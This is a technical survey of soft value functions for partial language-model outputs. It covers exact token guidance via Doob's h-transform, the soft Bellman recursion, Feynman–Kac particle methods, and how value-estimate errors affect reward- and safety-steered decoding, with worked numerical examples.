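# Soft value functions for partial language model outputs: what they encode and how their errors affect alignment

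## Steering a language model toward a reward

A soft value function scores an unfinished response by how much reward the finished response is likely to earn. A program can use this score to steer a language model toward high-reward responses, such as safe ones, without retraining it. The exact score has a simple formula, but nobody can compute it for realistic text, so practical systems use estimates. Errors in these estimates change which responses the model produces.

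A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the *prefix* s, which is the prompt together with the response so far. A program draws one token from these probabilities, appends it to the prefix, and repeats until it draws a marker for the end of the response. A *continuation* is everything that comes after a prefix. The probability of a complete response y, written π_ref(y), is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Here π_ref ("ref" for "reference") is the *base model*, the language model before any steering.

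A *reward*, r(y), is a score for a complete response y. It can come from a fixed rule, a classifier that detects harmful content, or a model trained on people's preferences between responses. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) uses a binary safety reward, given only once the response is complete, that is 1 if the whole response is safe and 0 if it is not.

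### The objective and its solution

The obvious goal would be the highest possible average reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain what goes wrong with it. The best model by that standard produces only the single highest-scoring response, or a handful if several tie, and this holds even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Earlier work had run into milder forms of this collapse in translation, summarisation and dialogue, where the text lost fluency and variety. The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from the base model. Developers then look for the model π that maximises

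J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E_π means the average over responses drawn from π. The *temperature* β sets the price of moving away, so a small β means strong steering. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

The KL divergence of the steered model from the base model is an average over responses drawn from the steered model. Each response contributes the logarithm of how many times more probable it is under the steered model than under the base model. The divergence is zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and infinite if the steered model can produce a response that the base model never would. Swapping the two models generally gives a different number.

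This objective has an exact solution, the *target distribution*:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving the formula for r(y) and substituting the result into J gives J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). A KL divergence is never negative, so J is largest at π = π*, and any other model falls short of that maximum by exactly β times its divergence from π*. Doing well on the objective is therefore the same task as sampling accurately from π*. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) uses this identity to treat steering as a sampling problem.

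Suppose the base model answers a prompt harmfully one time in ten, and the reward is 0 for an acceptable answer and −5 for a harmful one. Harmful answers make up about 3.9% of the target distribution with β = 5, about 0.075% with β = 1, and about five in a million with β = 0.5. Acceptable answers keep the same proportions relative to one another at every β, so the target preserves the variety of the base model.

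If the penalty for harm grows without limit, the weight exp(r/β) of a harmful response goes to zero. The target is then the base model *conditioned on* the response being acceptable, which gives unacceptable responses zero probability and rescales the rest. Much of the literature works with this special case because every weight is 0 or 1.

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. They separate choosing a target distribution from sampling from it, because each can fail independently. A wrong reward produces a bad target even if the sampling is accurate, while a wrong value function leaves the target unchanged but causes the sampler to draw from a different distribution.

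Theorists often measure a sampler's error with *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of |p(y) − q(y)| over all responses. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q assign to any one set of responses. A distance of 0.01 therefore guarantees that harmful responses are at most one percentage point more frequent than they should be. This bound is weak when the target probability of harmful responses is 0.075%, because a sampler that satisfies it could still produce them more than ten times as often as it should.

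### Why the target is hard to sample

The formula for π* gives the relative probability of any complete response, but it doesn't directly give the probability of the next token. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) calls the target "non-causal" because the right probability for the current token depends on rewards that arrive at the end. Finding out how often a response should begin with "Sure" would mean adding up the weights of every response that begins that way, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens.

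*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a toy example of how much checking partial outputs can reduce the number of model calls. The "language model" flips a fair coin for each of D binary digits, and the only acceptable response is all zeros. Generating complete strings until one passes takes D · 2^D calls to the model on average. With a checker that can tell after each digit whether the string can still be completed acceptably, 2D calls are enough. For D = 20, that is about 21 million calls without the checker and 40 with it. The answer to the coin example is easy to guess, but the paper also constructs a task in which every algorithm without such a checker needs at least 2^(D−1) calls in expectation, and another in which checking a finished string is easy but generating an acceptable one is NP-hard.

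### Three routes to the target

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights until the model approximates π* unaided. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method, works this way. After training, generating a response takes no more compute than before. Einbinder and colleagues note that the training is expensive, that it can damage general abilities and even earlier alignment, and that developers have to repeat it whenever the objective or the base model changes.

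Another option is to leave the weights unchanged, draw complete responses and select among them. In best-of-N sampling, a program draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. In rejection sampling, it keeps drawing and accepts each response with probability proportional to exp(r/β), which reproduces π* exactly. The number of draws needed depends on how rare good responses are. When the target is the base model conditioned on an acceptable response, the expected number of draws is one divided by the probability of an acceptable response. If nine responses in ten are acceptable, that's about 1.1 draws, and a more complex method is probably not worth the effort. If a hostile prompt leaves only one response in 10,000 acceptable, it's 10,000 draws. Best-of-N also delays the output, because it has to finish all its candidates before a user sees the first word. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues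 (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, selected among short blocks of tokens instead of complete responses, and matched the reward of ordinary best-of-N with up to ten times fewer candidates.

*Token guidance* multiplies the base probability of each possible next token by a score for the prefix that token would create, rescales the results to sum to 1, and samples from them, repeating this at every step. With the right score, this samples exactly from π*, and it can take far less computation than rejecting whole responses. Rohatgi and colleagues point out that π* may give each token at most twice the probability that the base model does, yet make some complete responses 2^H times as likely, where H is the number of steps. The computation rejection sampling needs depends on the factor of 2^H, while token guidance depends on the factor of 2 at each step.

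The score has to rate unfinished text by what can follow it. In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) had a model complete couplets whose first lines came from Shakespeare. In one case, the new line had to rhyme with "fear" and end after exactly ten syllables. After seven syllables, the line read "for this shall be the end. That's". The word "clear" would fit the grammar and the rhyme, but it would fall on the eighth syllable. The guided model produced "pretty" first, which put "clear" on the tenth. A score based only on the text so far would have no reason to favor "pretty", because it neither rhymes nor ends the line. The same problem arises in safety, where a harmless opening can make a harmful ending likely. Some methods apply a reward model built for complete responses directly to the fragment, which gives noisy signals, as *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) notes.

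### The score and its names

The right score is the *desirability* of a prefix:

h(s) = E[ exp(r(y)/β) given s ]

The average runs over the base model's continuations of s. When the target is the base model conditioned on an acceptable response, h(s) is the probability that the completed response will be acceptable. The *soft value*, V(s) = β log h(s), is the same quantity on the scale of the reward. Both differ from the *mean value*, the plain average of r(y) over the continuations. In the earlier example with β = 1, the bare prompt has a mean value of −0.5 and a soft value of about −0.10.

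Papers use different names for these functions, and the symbol V* has several meanings. Mudgal and colleagues use it for the mean value and prove that guidance with exp(V*/β) solves a reinforcement learning objective that applies to one token at a time, which they acknowledge is more restrictive than the objective for whole responses. In *Q♯*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) show that the mean value does not in general solve the whole-response problem, and give simple cases where it earns too little reward or strays too far from the base model. Two 2026 papers with overlapping authors use V* for different quantities. It means h in *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) and the logarithm of h in *The Power of Test-Time Training for Approximate Sampling* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2026). In *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*,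 Zhu and Lu (2026) follow Zhao and colleagues in using the term "twists".

| Paper | Name or symbol | Meaning in the notation used here |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and Klein | probability that a future attribute holds | h, for a yes/no condition |
| Zhao and colleagues | optimal twist, ψ* | h, up to a constant factor |
| Zhu and Lu | optimal twist, V* | h, up to a constant factor |
| Rohatgi and colleagues | V*_tilt and Q*_β | h and V |
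| Golowich and colleagues, *Reject, Resample, Repeat* | value function, V* | h |
| Golowich and colleagues, *The Power of Test-Time Training* | value function, V* | V with β = 1 |
| Zhou and colleagues | soft value, with η for β | V |
| Mudgal and colleagues | value function, V*; its learned version is a "prefix scorer" | mean value |
| Einbinder and colleagues | value function, V | mean value, here the probability of a safe ending |

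The word "desirability" comes from control theory, where *Decision, Inference, and Information* uses it for the same kind of weighted sum over futures. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) uses the term "survival function" for the yes/no case and identifies the exact next-token rule as a Doob h-transform, a standard construction in probability theory.

The exact h can't be computed in practice, so guidance uses an estimate. One way to estimate it is to sample complete continuations, called *rollouts*, and measure their rewards. Another is to train a *value model* to predict the value of a prefix. In work on mathematical reasoning, this is often called a process reward model. The *error factor* e(s) is the estimated desirability divided by the true one, so e = 1 means no error. The *Bellman error*, which can be computed without the true value, compares the estimate at a prefix with the average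 of the estimates over its possible next tokens. The two would be equal if the estimates were exact. *Sequential Monte Carlo* extends many partial responses, called particles, in parallel, copying the promising ones and dropping the others.

### From future discriminators to imperfect values

In 2021, Yang and Klein used a small classifier to predict from a prefix whether the finished text would have some attribute. Their method succeeded on the couplets 44% of the time, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned model and 0% for the base model. In 2023, Mudgal and colleagues extended the idea to general rewards and the KL penalty, using the mean value as the score. Zhao and colleagues moved to the exact quantity, h, in 2024. They trained twists to approximate it and used sequential Monte Carlo to correct for the twists' errors. From 2025 on, researchers studied the errors themselves. Rohatgi and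 colleagues showed that small errors in the value can accumulate over a long response. In 2026, Zhu and Lu, as well as Golowich and colleagues in two papers, studied how much extra computation it takes to correct for them. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi showed that with exact prefix values, sampling a response of n tokens takes a number of queries proportional to n. If the values are only correct to within a constant factor, every algorithm needs nearly n² queries in the worst case, unless it has more information about the target.

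## How an exact prefix value steers each token

Token guidance commits to each token before any ending exists, yet with the exact desirability h its finished responses follow the target distribution π* exactly. The proof is short and uses two facts about h. At a complete response y nothing remains to average over, so h(y) = exp(r(y)/β). At an earlier prefix s, every continuation consists of a next token a and whatever comes after it. The average over continuations is therefore an average, over next tokens, of the averages that come later:

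h(s) = Σ_a π_ref(a | s) · h(sa)

Here sa is the prefix s with the token a appended. The end-of-response marker counts as a token, and a length limit ensures that every response ends.

### Why the ratios cancel

Token guidance gives each next token a weight of π_ref(a | s) · h(sa) and divides by the sum of the weights. By the equation above, that sum is h(s), the desirability of the current prefix. The guided probability of a is then

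q(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) · h(sa) / h(s)

Let s₀ be the prompt, s₁ the prompt with one token, and so on up to the complete response s_T = y. The probability of the whole response is the product of its token probabilities:

q(y) = π_ref(y) · [h(s₁)/h(s₀)] · [h(s₂)/h(s₁)] · … · [h(s_T)/h(s_{T−1})]

Each intermediate value appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so the product telescopes to π_ref(y) · h(y)/h(s₀). Here h(y) is exp(r(y)/β), and h(s₀) is the average of exp(r/β) over all of the base model's responses to the prompt, which is the constant Z. So q(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)/Z, which is π*(y). Division by zero never occurs, because a token that leads to a prefix with h = 0 has a guided probability of zero.

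The same argument holds for steps of any size. *Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (2025) applies the formula to whole reasoning steps and proves that the resulting chains have the same distribution as finished chains reweighted by their exponentiated reward. The paper also mentions soft best-of-N, which needs no prefix scores. This method draws N complete responses and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to their exponentiated rewards. Its distribution approaches the same target, with an error that shrinks like 1/N.

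### A choice between two tokens

Suppose the base model starts a response with token A 80% of the time and token B 20% of the time. Half of the responses that start with A are acceptable, compared with 95% of those that start with B. The target is the base model conditioned on an acceptable response, so h is the probability of an acceptable ending. At the prompt, h equals 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.59.

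| First token | Base probability | h after the token | Ratio to h at the prompt | Guided probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.847 | 0.678 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.95 | 1.610 | 0.322 |

Rejection sampling gives the same answer. Of 1,000 complete responses from the base model, about 400 start with A and are acceptable, and about 190 start with B and are acceptable. A's share of the acceptable responses is 400/590, or 0.678.

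Guidance still makes A more likely than B, although A is much the riskier start, because most acceptable responses begin with A and the target keeps acceptable responses in their original proportions. Guidance on later tokens then avoids the bad endings after A. A sampler that always took the safest next token would start with B every time and never produce the responses that start with A, which make up two thirds of the target.

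Hard masking errs in the other direction. It is commonly used to make a model's output obey a formal grammar, such as that of a programming language, and it removes only the tokens that the grammar rules out at the current point. *Attention Meets Reachability* contrasts it with true conditioning. In the example, A and B can both still lead to an acceptable ending, so a mask leaves their probabilities at 0.8 and 0.2 and blocks the unacceptable endings later. Every response is acceptable, but 80% start with A instead of 67.8%.

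A finite penalty makes the steering weaker. If a harmful response has a reward of −5 and an acceptable one has a reward of 0, the guided probability of A is 0.679 at β = 1 and 0.739 at β = 5, and it approaches the base model's 0.8 as β grows.

### Doob's h-transform

Mathematicians call the guided formula Doob's h-transform. It applies to a *Markov chain*, a random process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. For a language model, the state has to be the whole prefix rather than the latest token, because each token depends on all the tokens before it. Each step makes the prefix longer, so the chain never returns to an earlier state.

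Doob (1957), in *Conditional brownian motion and the boundary limits of harmonic functions*, took Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk, and multiplied the probability density for moving from one point to another by h(new point)/h(old point), where h is a positive function. If h is *harmonic*, meaning that its value at each point equals its average over the places where the process may go next, the new process behaves like Brownian motion conditioned on where it ends up. Doob called its trajectories "conditional Brownian paths". The averaging equation for desirability is the same condition, with tokens in place of movements.

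For example, a gambler bets one dollar at a time on fair coin flips until she has either nothing or 100 dollars. Her chance of reaching 100 from x dollars is x/100, which is a harmonic function because the average of x − 1 and x + 1 is x. The h-transform changes her chance of winning the next flip from 1/2 to (x + 1)/(2x), which is how often gamblers with x dollars win the next flip if we count only those who go on to reach 100. This chance is 100% with one dollar left, 75% with two dollars, and 51% with 50 dollars, so the correction is large when she is close to ruin and very small elsewhere. Similarly, exact guidance of a language model departs from the base model only where the possible next tokens differ in desirability.

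The gambler can take as many flips as she needs. If she had a deadline, her chance of success would depend on the number of flips left as well as on her money. *Nonequilibrium Markov processes conditioned on large deviations* (2014) covers this case, where h must depend on both state and time and the averaging condition becomes "space-time harmonic". For a language model, the value function doesn't need time as a separate input, because the prefix already determines the number of tokens so far.

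Taking several steps of the transformed chain also gives the same distribution as transforming several steps at once. *At the Edge of Criticality* (2016) shows this for general chains by the same cancellation. Guiding blocks of ten tokens with exact values therefore gives the same distribution as guiding one token at a time.

Doob also allowed h to be *superharmonic*, meaning that its average over the next positions can be lower than its current value. The transformed probabilities may then add up to less than one, and the missing probability is the chance that the process stops. A language model has to produce some token, so token guidance rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If the estimate lacks the averaging property, this rescaling divides by a number that differs from the estimate at the current prefix, so the terms in the product do not cancel.

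### The soft Bellman recursion

Taking logarithms of the averaging equation turns it into a recursion for the soft value V(s) = β log h(s):

V(s) = β log Σ_a π_ref(a | s) · exp(V(sa)/β),  with V(y) = r(y) at a complete response

In control theory, a Bellman equation relates the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it. The usual version takes the maximum over the available actions. The version here is called "soft" because it replaces the maximum with a smooth average that gives more weight to high values.

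The recursion also answers an optimisation problem. Suppose a sampler at prefix s may choose any distribution p over the next token, and its score is

Σ_a p(a) · V(sa) − β · KL(p ‖ π_ref(· | s))

This is the regularised objective for a single token, with V(sa) in place of the reward. Its maximum is V(s), which the guided distribution q(· | s) achieves. By induction backward from the ends of responses, V(s) is the best regularised score that any sampler can reach from s onward. At the prompt, V equals β log Z, the maximum of the whole objective J.

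Todorov, in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, derived this structure for control problems in general. His controller may rescale the transition probabilities of a Markov chain, and pays the KL divergence between the new probabilities and the old ones. Each state also has a cost of its own. An ordinary Bellman equation contains a minimum over actions, which makes it nonlinear and usually impossible to solve by formula. In Todorov's problems the minimum has a closed form, and exponentiating the equation makes it linear:

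z(i) = exp(−cost(i)) · Σ_j p(i → j) · z(j)

Here z(i) is exp(−v(i)), and v(i) is the lowest expected total cost from state i. If the only cost comes at the end, this is the averaging equation for h. Todorov (2009) named z the "desirability function" in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*. In one of his examples, a single coin toss costs 1 for heads and nothing for tails. The best controller biases a fair coin so that heads comes up 27% of the time. Ruling out heads altogether would increase the KL cost by more than it would reduce the expected toss cost.

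Linearity makes it possible to estimate desirability, h, by sampling only from the base model, even though the steered model will behave differently. Todorov writes h as an expectation over trajectories of the passive, or uncontrolled, system, which for a language model are continuations from the unmodified base model. In most control problems, by contrast, the value of a state depends on acting well afterwards, so estimating it requires a good policy for the future.

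### Desirability along a response

The averaging equation also implies that, as the base model writes, the expected desirability h after one more token equals its current value, whatever the prefix. This makes h a *martingale*, the mathematical model of a fair game. Doob used the same property for a harmonic function along a Brownian path. In the two-token example, desirability starts at 0.59, moves to 0.5 or 0.95 after the first token, and ends at 0 or 1. Its probability-weighted average is 0.59 at every step.

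Under guidance, h rises on average instead of staying constant, because the sampler picks tokens with high desirability more often. In the example, the mean of h after the first token is 0.678 × 0.5 + 0.322 × 0.95, or about 0.645, and at the end it is 1. h can still fall along a particular response, as it does whenever the sampler picks A.

Exact guidance limits how often desirability h falls far below its value at the prompt. The average of 1/h cannot rise from one token to the next, because the factor h(sa) in the guided probability cancels the 1/h(sa). By Ville's inequality, a standard result about non-negative processes of this kind, the probability that a guided response ever reaches a prefix with desirability k times lower than at the prompt is at most 1/k. For example, at most one response in a hundred ever drops to a hundredth of its starting desirability.

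Each change in V also has an exact meaning for the token that caused it. Rearranging the guided formula gives

V(sa) − V(s) = β · log( π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) )

A token is more probable under the target than under the base model if it raises the soft value, and less probable if it lowers it. These changes in soft value sum to r(y) − V(s₀) over a response, so the soft value divides a reward that arrives only at the end into one contribution per token. Golowich and colleagues use the ratio h(sa)/h(s) to measure how difficult a steering problem is. If this ratio never exceeds a constant C, the target never makes a next token more than C times as likely as the base model does.

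### The Feynman–Kac view

Token guidance changes the probabilities from which each token comes. Another approach leaves the base model's probabilities alone and corrects with weights. Its mathematical form is a *Feynman–Kac model*, which starts from a Markov chain, gives each state a non-negative *potential*, and reweights every path by the product of the potentials along it:

new probability of a path = (1/constant) · (product of potentials G_t) · (original probability)

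*A Backward Particle Interpretation of Feynman-Kac Formulae* (Del Moral, Doucet and Singh, 2009) traces Feynman-Kac models to Mark Kac's 1949 work on continuous-time processes. The name also refers to Richard Feynman's path integrals in quantum mechanics, which replace a single trajectory with a weighted sum over all possible ones.

If the potentials lie between 0 and 1, they can be read as the probabilities that a particle survives at each state as it moves at random through an environment that may absorb it. The reweighted distribution describes the paths of the particles that survive. *Particle Methods* (Del Moral and Doucet, 2014) begins with a random walk that must stay inside an interval for n steps. The simplest method is to run many independent walks and discard those that leave. The chance Z that a walk survives shrinks exponentially with n, and the estimate of Z from N walks has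 a relative variance of (1 − Z)/(NZ). If one walk in 10,000 survives on average, 10,000 walks give a relative variance of about 1, and in 37% of such sets of walks, none survives.

Because the weight is a product over steps, an algorithm can apply each factor as soon as its step happens. This is the basic idea of sequential Monte Carlo. In Del Moral and Doucet's version, the algorithm runs many walks in parallel. After each step, it replaces each walk that has left the interval with a copy of a randomly chosen walk still inside, so it continues computing only walks that can still succeed. The product of the fractions that survive each step is an unbiased estimate of Z.

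For a language model, the chain is the growing prefix, and the potentials can be chosen in more than one way. One option is to set every potential to 1 until the response is complete and then apply exp(r(y)/β), which gives soft best-of-N. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026) describes the counterpart for image-generating models as the simplest exact algorithm, since its result converges to the target as the number of samples grows. However, if good outputs are rare, nearly all the weight lands on a few samples.

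A better option spreads the same weight over the response, with the potentials

G_t = h(s_t)/h(s_{t−1})

The per-token factors multiply to exp(r(y)/β)/Z, so the distribution over complete responses does not change, but each factor now carries information about the ending. In the two-token example, 1,000 particles drawn from the base model would include about 800 with A, weighted 0.847 each, and about 200 with B, weighted 1.610 each. Resampling in proportion to weight leaves about 678 with A and 322 with B, which matches the guided probabilities.

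Zhu and Lu consider the case where the values are approximate. If an estimate ĥ equals exp(r(y)/β) at complete responses, the product of the ratios along a response is exp(r(y)/β)/ĥ(s₀), whatever values ĥ takes at the prefixes in between. Since ĥ(s₀) is the same for every response to a prompt, errors at intermediate prefixes don't change the distribution the particle method targets. But they make the method copy the wrong particles, so it needs more particles.

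Particles can also draw their tokens by token guidance instead of from the base model. Zhao and colleagues show that the weight for a step is then

Σ_a π_ref(a | s) · ĥ(sa) / ĥ(s)

which is the average estimate over the next tokens divided by the estimate at the current prefix. With the exact h this equals 1 at every prefix, so there is nothing to correct and a single particle suffices. Any departure from 1 is the Bellman error of ĥ, and it is also the factor that fails to cancel when token guidance runs without weights. How the particles choose tokens matters even when the values are perfect. Golowich and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, ordinary sequential Monte Carlo with tokens from the base model needs a number of particles that grows at least with the square root of the response length, even with exact values. Resampling from a finite population adds randomness of its own at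 each step.

### Which comparisons matter

Token guidance compares only *siblings*, which are prefixes that differ only in their latest token. If a scorer doubles the desirability of every sibling, the doubling cancels when the program rescales the probabilities. Equivalently, adding the same number to every sibling's soft value changes nothing. The factor or added number could even differ from one set of siblings to the next without affecting the sampled text.

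Wang, Bi and Song (2026), in *Q-Steer*, tested this in molecule design. Their language models wrote molecules as strings of characters, and a program scored each string only when it was complete. A second model, trained beforehand on scored molecules, predicted the final score for each possible next character, and the system added a bonus based on these predictions to the generator's raw scores for those characters. The tests covered eight combinations of two generator types and four training methods, with 23 tasks per combination. The bonus raised the average score in every combination and improved scores on 18 to 20 of the 23 tasks in each. Giving every next character the same value, based on the whole prefix, had almost no effect. Assigning the predictions to the wrong characters made the results worse.

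These controls support the point about siblings, but the experiment did not test exact guidance, because Wang and colleagues predicted the mean reward and then standardised and clipped the bonus. They describe the link to Doob's transform as an explanation of the design, not a theorem about it. The gains also came with less variety. With one training method, the share of valid molecules that were unique fell by 21 percentage points.

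Particle methods need a more accurate scorer than token guidance does, because they compare prefixes with different histories. In a longer version of the two-token example, where several tokens follow A or B, a scorer might rate A and B correctly but rate every longer prefix that begins with A ten times too high. Token guidance would still be exact, because the factor of ten applies equally to all sibling tokens. But in a particle method, resampling after the second token would raise the share of particles that begin with A from about 68% to about 95%. The true reward reverses this error at the end, so the final proportions are correct with enough particles, but a small population may by then have lost every particle that began with B.

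A scorer can be perfect for choosing tokens but still poor for choosing among particles. Errors that depend only on length don't affect the choice among particles, provided that the method compares particles of the same length. If the scorer were ten times too high for every two-token prefix, all the weights would grow by the same factor and the resampling would not change. This is why Zhao and colleagues define their optimal twists only up to a constant at each length.

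### What inexact guidance costs

A sampler's shortfall on the regularised objective J is β · KL(π ‖ π*), the identity that Rohatgi and colleagues use. Because the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, this divergence splits into one term per token:

J(π*) − J(π) = β · Σ_t E_π[ KL( π(· | s_t) ‖ π*(· | s_t) ) ]

Each term compares the sampler's next-token probabilities with the exact ones. The terms are averaged over prefixes that the sampler produces, so a mistake at a prefix it never reaches does not change the average.

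In the two-token example with β = 1 and a reward of −5 for harm, the best possible score is −0.523 and the unsteered base model scores −2.05, a shortfall of 1.527. The choice of the first token accounts for only 0.036 of this, and the endings account for the rest. A sampler that drew the first token from the base model and used exact guidance after it would therefore fall short by only 0.036. It would produce harmful responses 0.54% of the time, compared with 0.47% under the target. A sampler that always started with B and then used exact guidance would produce harmful responses only 0.035% of the time, but its shortfall would be 1.137 because it would never produce a response that begins with A.

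## What the value says about the future of a response

The soft value V(s) = β log h(s) combines the rewards of all the endings the base model might give a prefix into one number. This number depends only on how often each reward occurs among those endings and on the temperature β, which sets how much the best endings count. Zhou and colleagues point out that anyone who knows the distribution of final rewards after a prefix can compute its soft value at every temperature, so one trained predictor of that distribution can serve many temperatures.

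### An average that leans toward good endings

When β is large, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and V is close to the mean value. When β is small, the highest reward outweighs all the others, and V approaches the best reward that the base model can reach from the prefix. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that this kind of average always lies between the mean and the maximum.

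Suppose prefix X always leads to a reward of 0.5, while prefix Y leads to 1 or 0 with equal chance. Both have a mean value of 0.5, and V(X) is 0.5 at every β. For Y,

V(Y) = β log( ½ · exp(1/β) + ½ )

This is about 0.93 at β = 0.1, 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.51 at β = 10. If β is large compared with the spread of the rewards, a simple expansion gives nearly the same numbers:

V(s) ≈ E[r] + Var[r]/(2β)

Y's rewards have a variance of 0.25, so the expansion gives 0.5125 at β = 10 and 0.625 at β = 1. At β = 0.1 it gives 1.75, which is impossible because no ending has a reward above 1. For small β, a better approximation is the best reward plus β times the logarithm of its probability. For Y at β = 0.1, that is 1 + 0.1 · log 0.5, or about 0.93. Making the best ending ten times rarer lowers V by about 2.3β.

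That last term affects guidance even when β is tiny, because guidance uses exp(V/β) and dividing by β cancels the term's factor of β. Without the term, guidance would only separate partial responses that can still reach a good ending from those that can't, as a grammar mask does.

Some practical systems use the mean instead. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026), a paper on image generators, defines the soft value but trains its predictor on the mean because this made training more stable. According to the paper, the two agree to leading order in the reward scale. The first term the mean omits is the variance term, which accounts for the whole difference between X and Y.

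If the reward comes from people's preferences, desirability can be expressed in terms of odds. *PITA* (Bobbili, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two rewards is the log-odds that people prefer one response to the other. At β = 1, a prefix's desirability is then proportional to the average odds that its endings beat a fixed reference response. An ending that wins 99% of these comparisons has odds of 99, so it counts 99 times as much as an ending that wins half, which has odds of 1.

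### Why a gamble can outrank a certainty

At β = 0.1, guidance gives Y the same weight as a prefix that is certain to earn 0.93, although the base model earns only 0.5 from Y on average. This weight is right only if guidance continues, because V(s) is the best regularised score that any sampler can reach from s onward. For Y, the best sampler takes the good branch 99.995% of the time and earns almost 1, minus a penalty of about 0.07 for moving away from the base model. At β = 10 the penalty is weighted more heavily, so the best sampler takes the good branch only 52.5% of the time.

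If guidance stops after Y, half of the responses get zero reward. Partial guidance can even do worse than none. Suppose Y has only a 40% chance of the good ending, and the base model chooses X and Y equally often. V(Y) is still 0.91 at β = 0.1, so guidance picks Y 98% of the time. Guiding only this token and letting the base model finish would give an average reward of about 0.40, compared with 0.45 for the base model alone.

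If a sampler chooses only the current token and the base model writes the rest, the mean value is the right score because it is the expected reward of the base model's continuation. The best regularised choice then weights each token by exp(mean value/β), which is the solution to the one-token objective that Mudgal and colleagues studied. The soft value instead describes the reward a sampler can get when it also guides the later tokens.

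The soft value also assumes that the sampler controls everything after the prefix. This is true within a single response, where each token fully determines the next prefix. The assumption fails if a user's reply or a tool's output decides which branch Y takes. The general equations that Zhou and colleagues start from take a plain average over events outside the sampler's control, so in that case Y would be worth 0.5 at every β. Applying the exponential average to a whole conversation would count favorable user replies as if the model could choose them.

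Zhou and colleagues use a similar pair of prefixes to show how mean-value guidance can fail. One branch always earns a reward of 0.1, and the other earns 1 with probability 0.05 and otherwise 0. The mean value is higher for the certain branch, at 0.1 compared with 0.05. The soft value is higher for the risky branch once β is below about 0.73, and at β = 0.1 the risky branch has a soft value of 0.70. As β approaches zero, mean-value guidance always takes the certain branch and earns 0.1, while exact guidance takes the risky branch, steers to the good ending and earns 1.

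They also compared the two kinds of guidance on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A value model with 1 billion parameters guided two Llama models with 8 billion parameters each.

| Base model and test | Accuracy: base | Accuracy: mean value | Accuracy: soft value | KL: mean value | KL: soft value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 69.1% | 77.8% | 78.4% | 6.39 | 2.65 |
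| Llama 3.1, GSM8K | 82.9% | 84.5% | 85.1% | 7.43 | 3.67 |
| Llama 3, MATH (competition problems) | 25.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| Llama 3.1, MATH | 43.9% | 45.3% | 46.7% | 26.8 | 8.69 |

Accuracy differed little, but soft-value guidance stayed much closer to the base model. With a yes/no reward, both values rise with the probability p of success, so they rank prefixes in the same order and differ only in how strongly they separate them. At β = 0.1, doubling p from 0.5 to 1 multiplies a token's weight by 148 under mean-value guidance and by 2 under soft-value guidance. Doubling p from 0.01 to 0.02 multiplies the weight by only 1.1 under the mean value and by about 2 under the soft value. Mean-value guidance therefore separates prefixes most strongly when they are already good, which would explain its greater divergence from the base model. The two methods also differ in how they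 collect training data and fit the predictor, so the choice of value may not account for the whole gap.

### How the chance of harm enters

In the simplest safety case, an acceptable ending has a reward of 0 and a harmful ending has a reward of −C. If the base model ends harmfully with probability p after a prefix, then

V = β log( 1 − p · (1 − exp(−C/β)) )

For large C, V is close to β log(1 − p), and the desirability is close to 1 − p, the probability of an acceptable ending. Einbinder and colleagues view that probability as the output of a classifier that reads an unfinished response. For a yes/no harm, knowing that probability is enough to compute V for every penalty and temperature. The table uses β = 1.

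| Probability of harm | Mean value, C = 5 | Soft value, C = 5 | Soft value, unlimited C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −0.005 | −0.001 | −0.001 |
| 0.002 | −0.010 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| 0.5 | −2.50 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 0.9 | −4.50 | −2.24 | −2.30 |
| 0.99 | −4.95 | −4.09 | −4.61 |

Suppose two sibling tokens have equal base probabilities and lead to harm with probabilities 0.001 and 0.002. With an unlimited penalty, exact guidance picks the safer token 50.03% of the time. If the probabilities of harm are instead 0.9 and 0.99, the desirabilities are 0.1 and 0.01, and guidance picks the safer token 91% of the time. Exact guidance therefore changes the token probabilities mostly where safe endings are becoming scarce.

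Treating prefixes with 0.001 and 0.002 probabilities of a harmful ending as nearly equal is correct as long as guidance continues, because guidance can still block each harmful ending at the token where it separates from the acceptable ones. If guidance fails at that token, the second prefix leads to harm twice as often as the first, and the earlier choice between them has not compensated for the difference. Such small probabilities are also difficult to estimate from samples.

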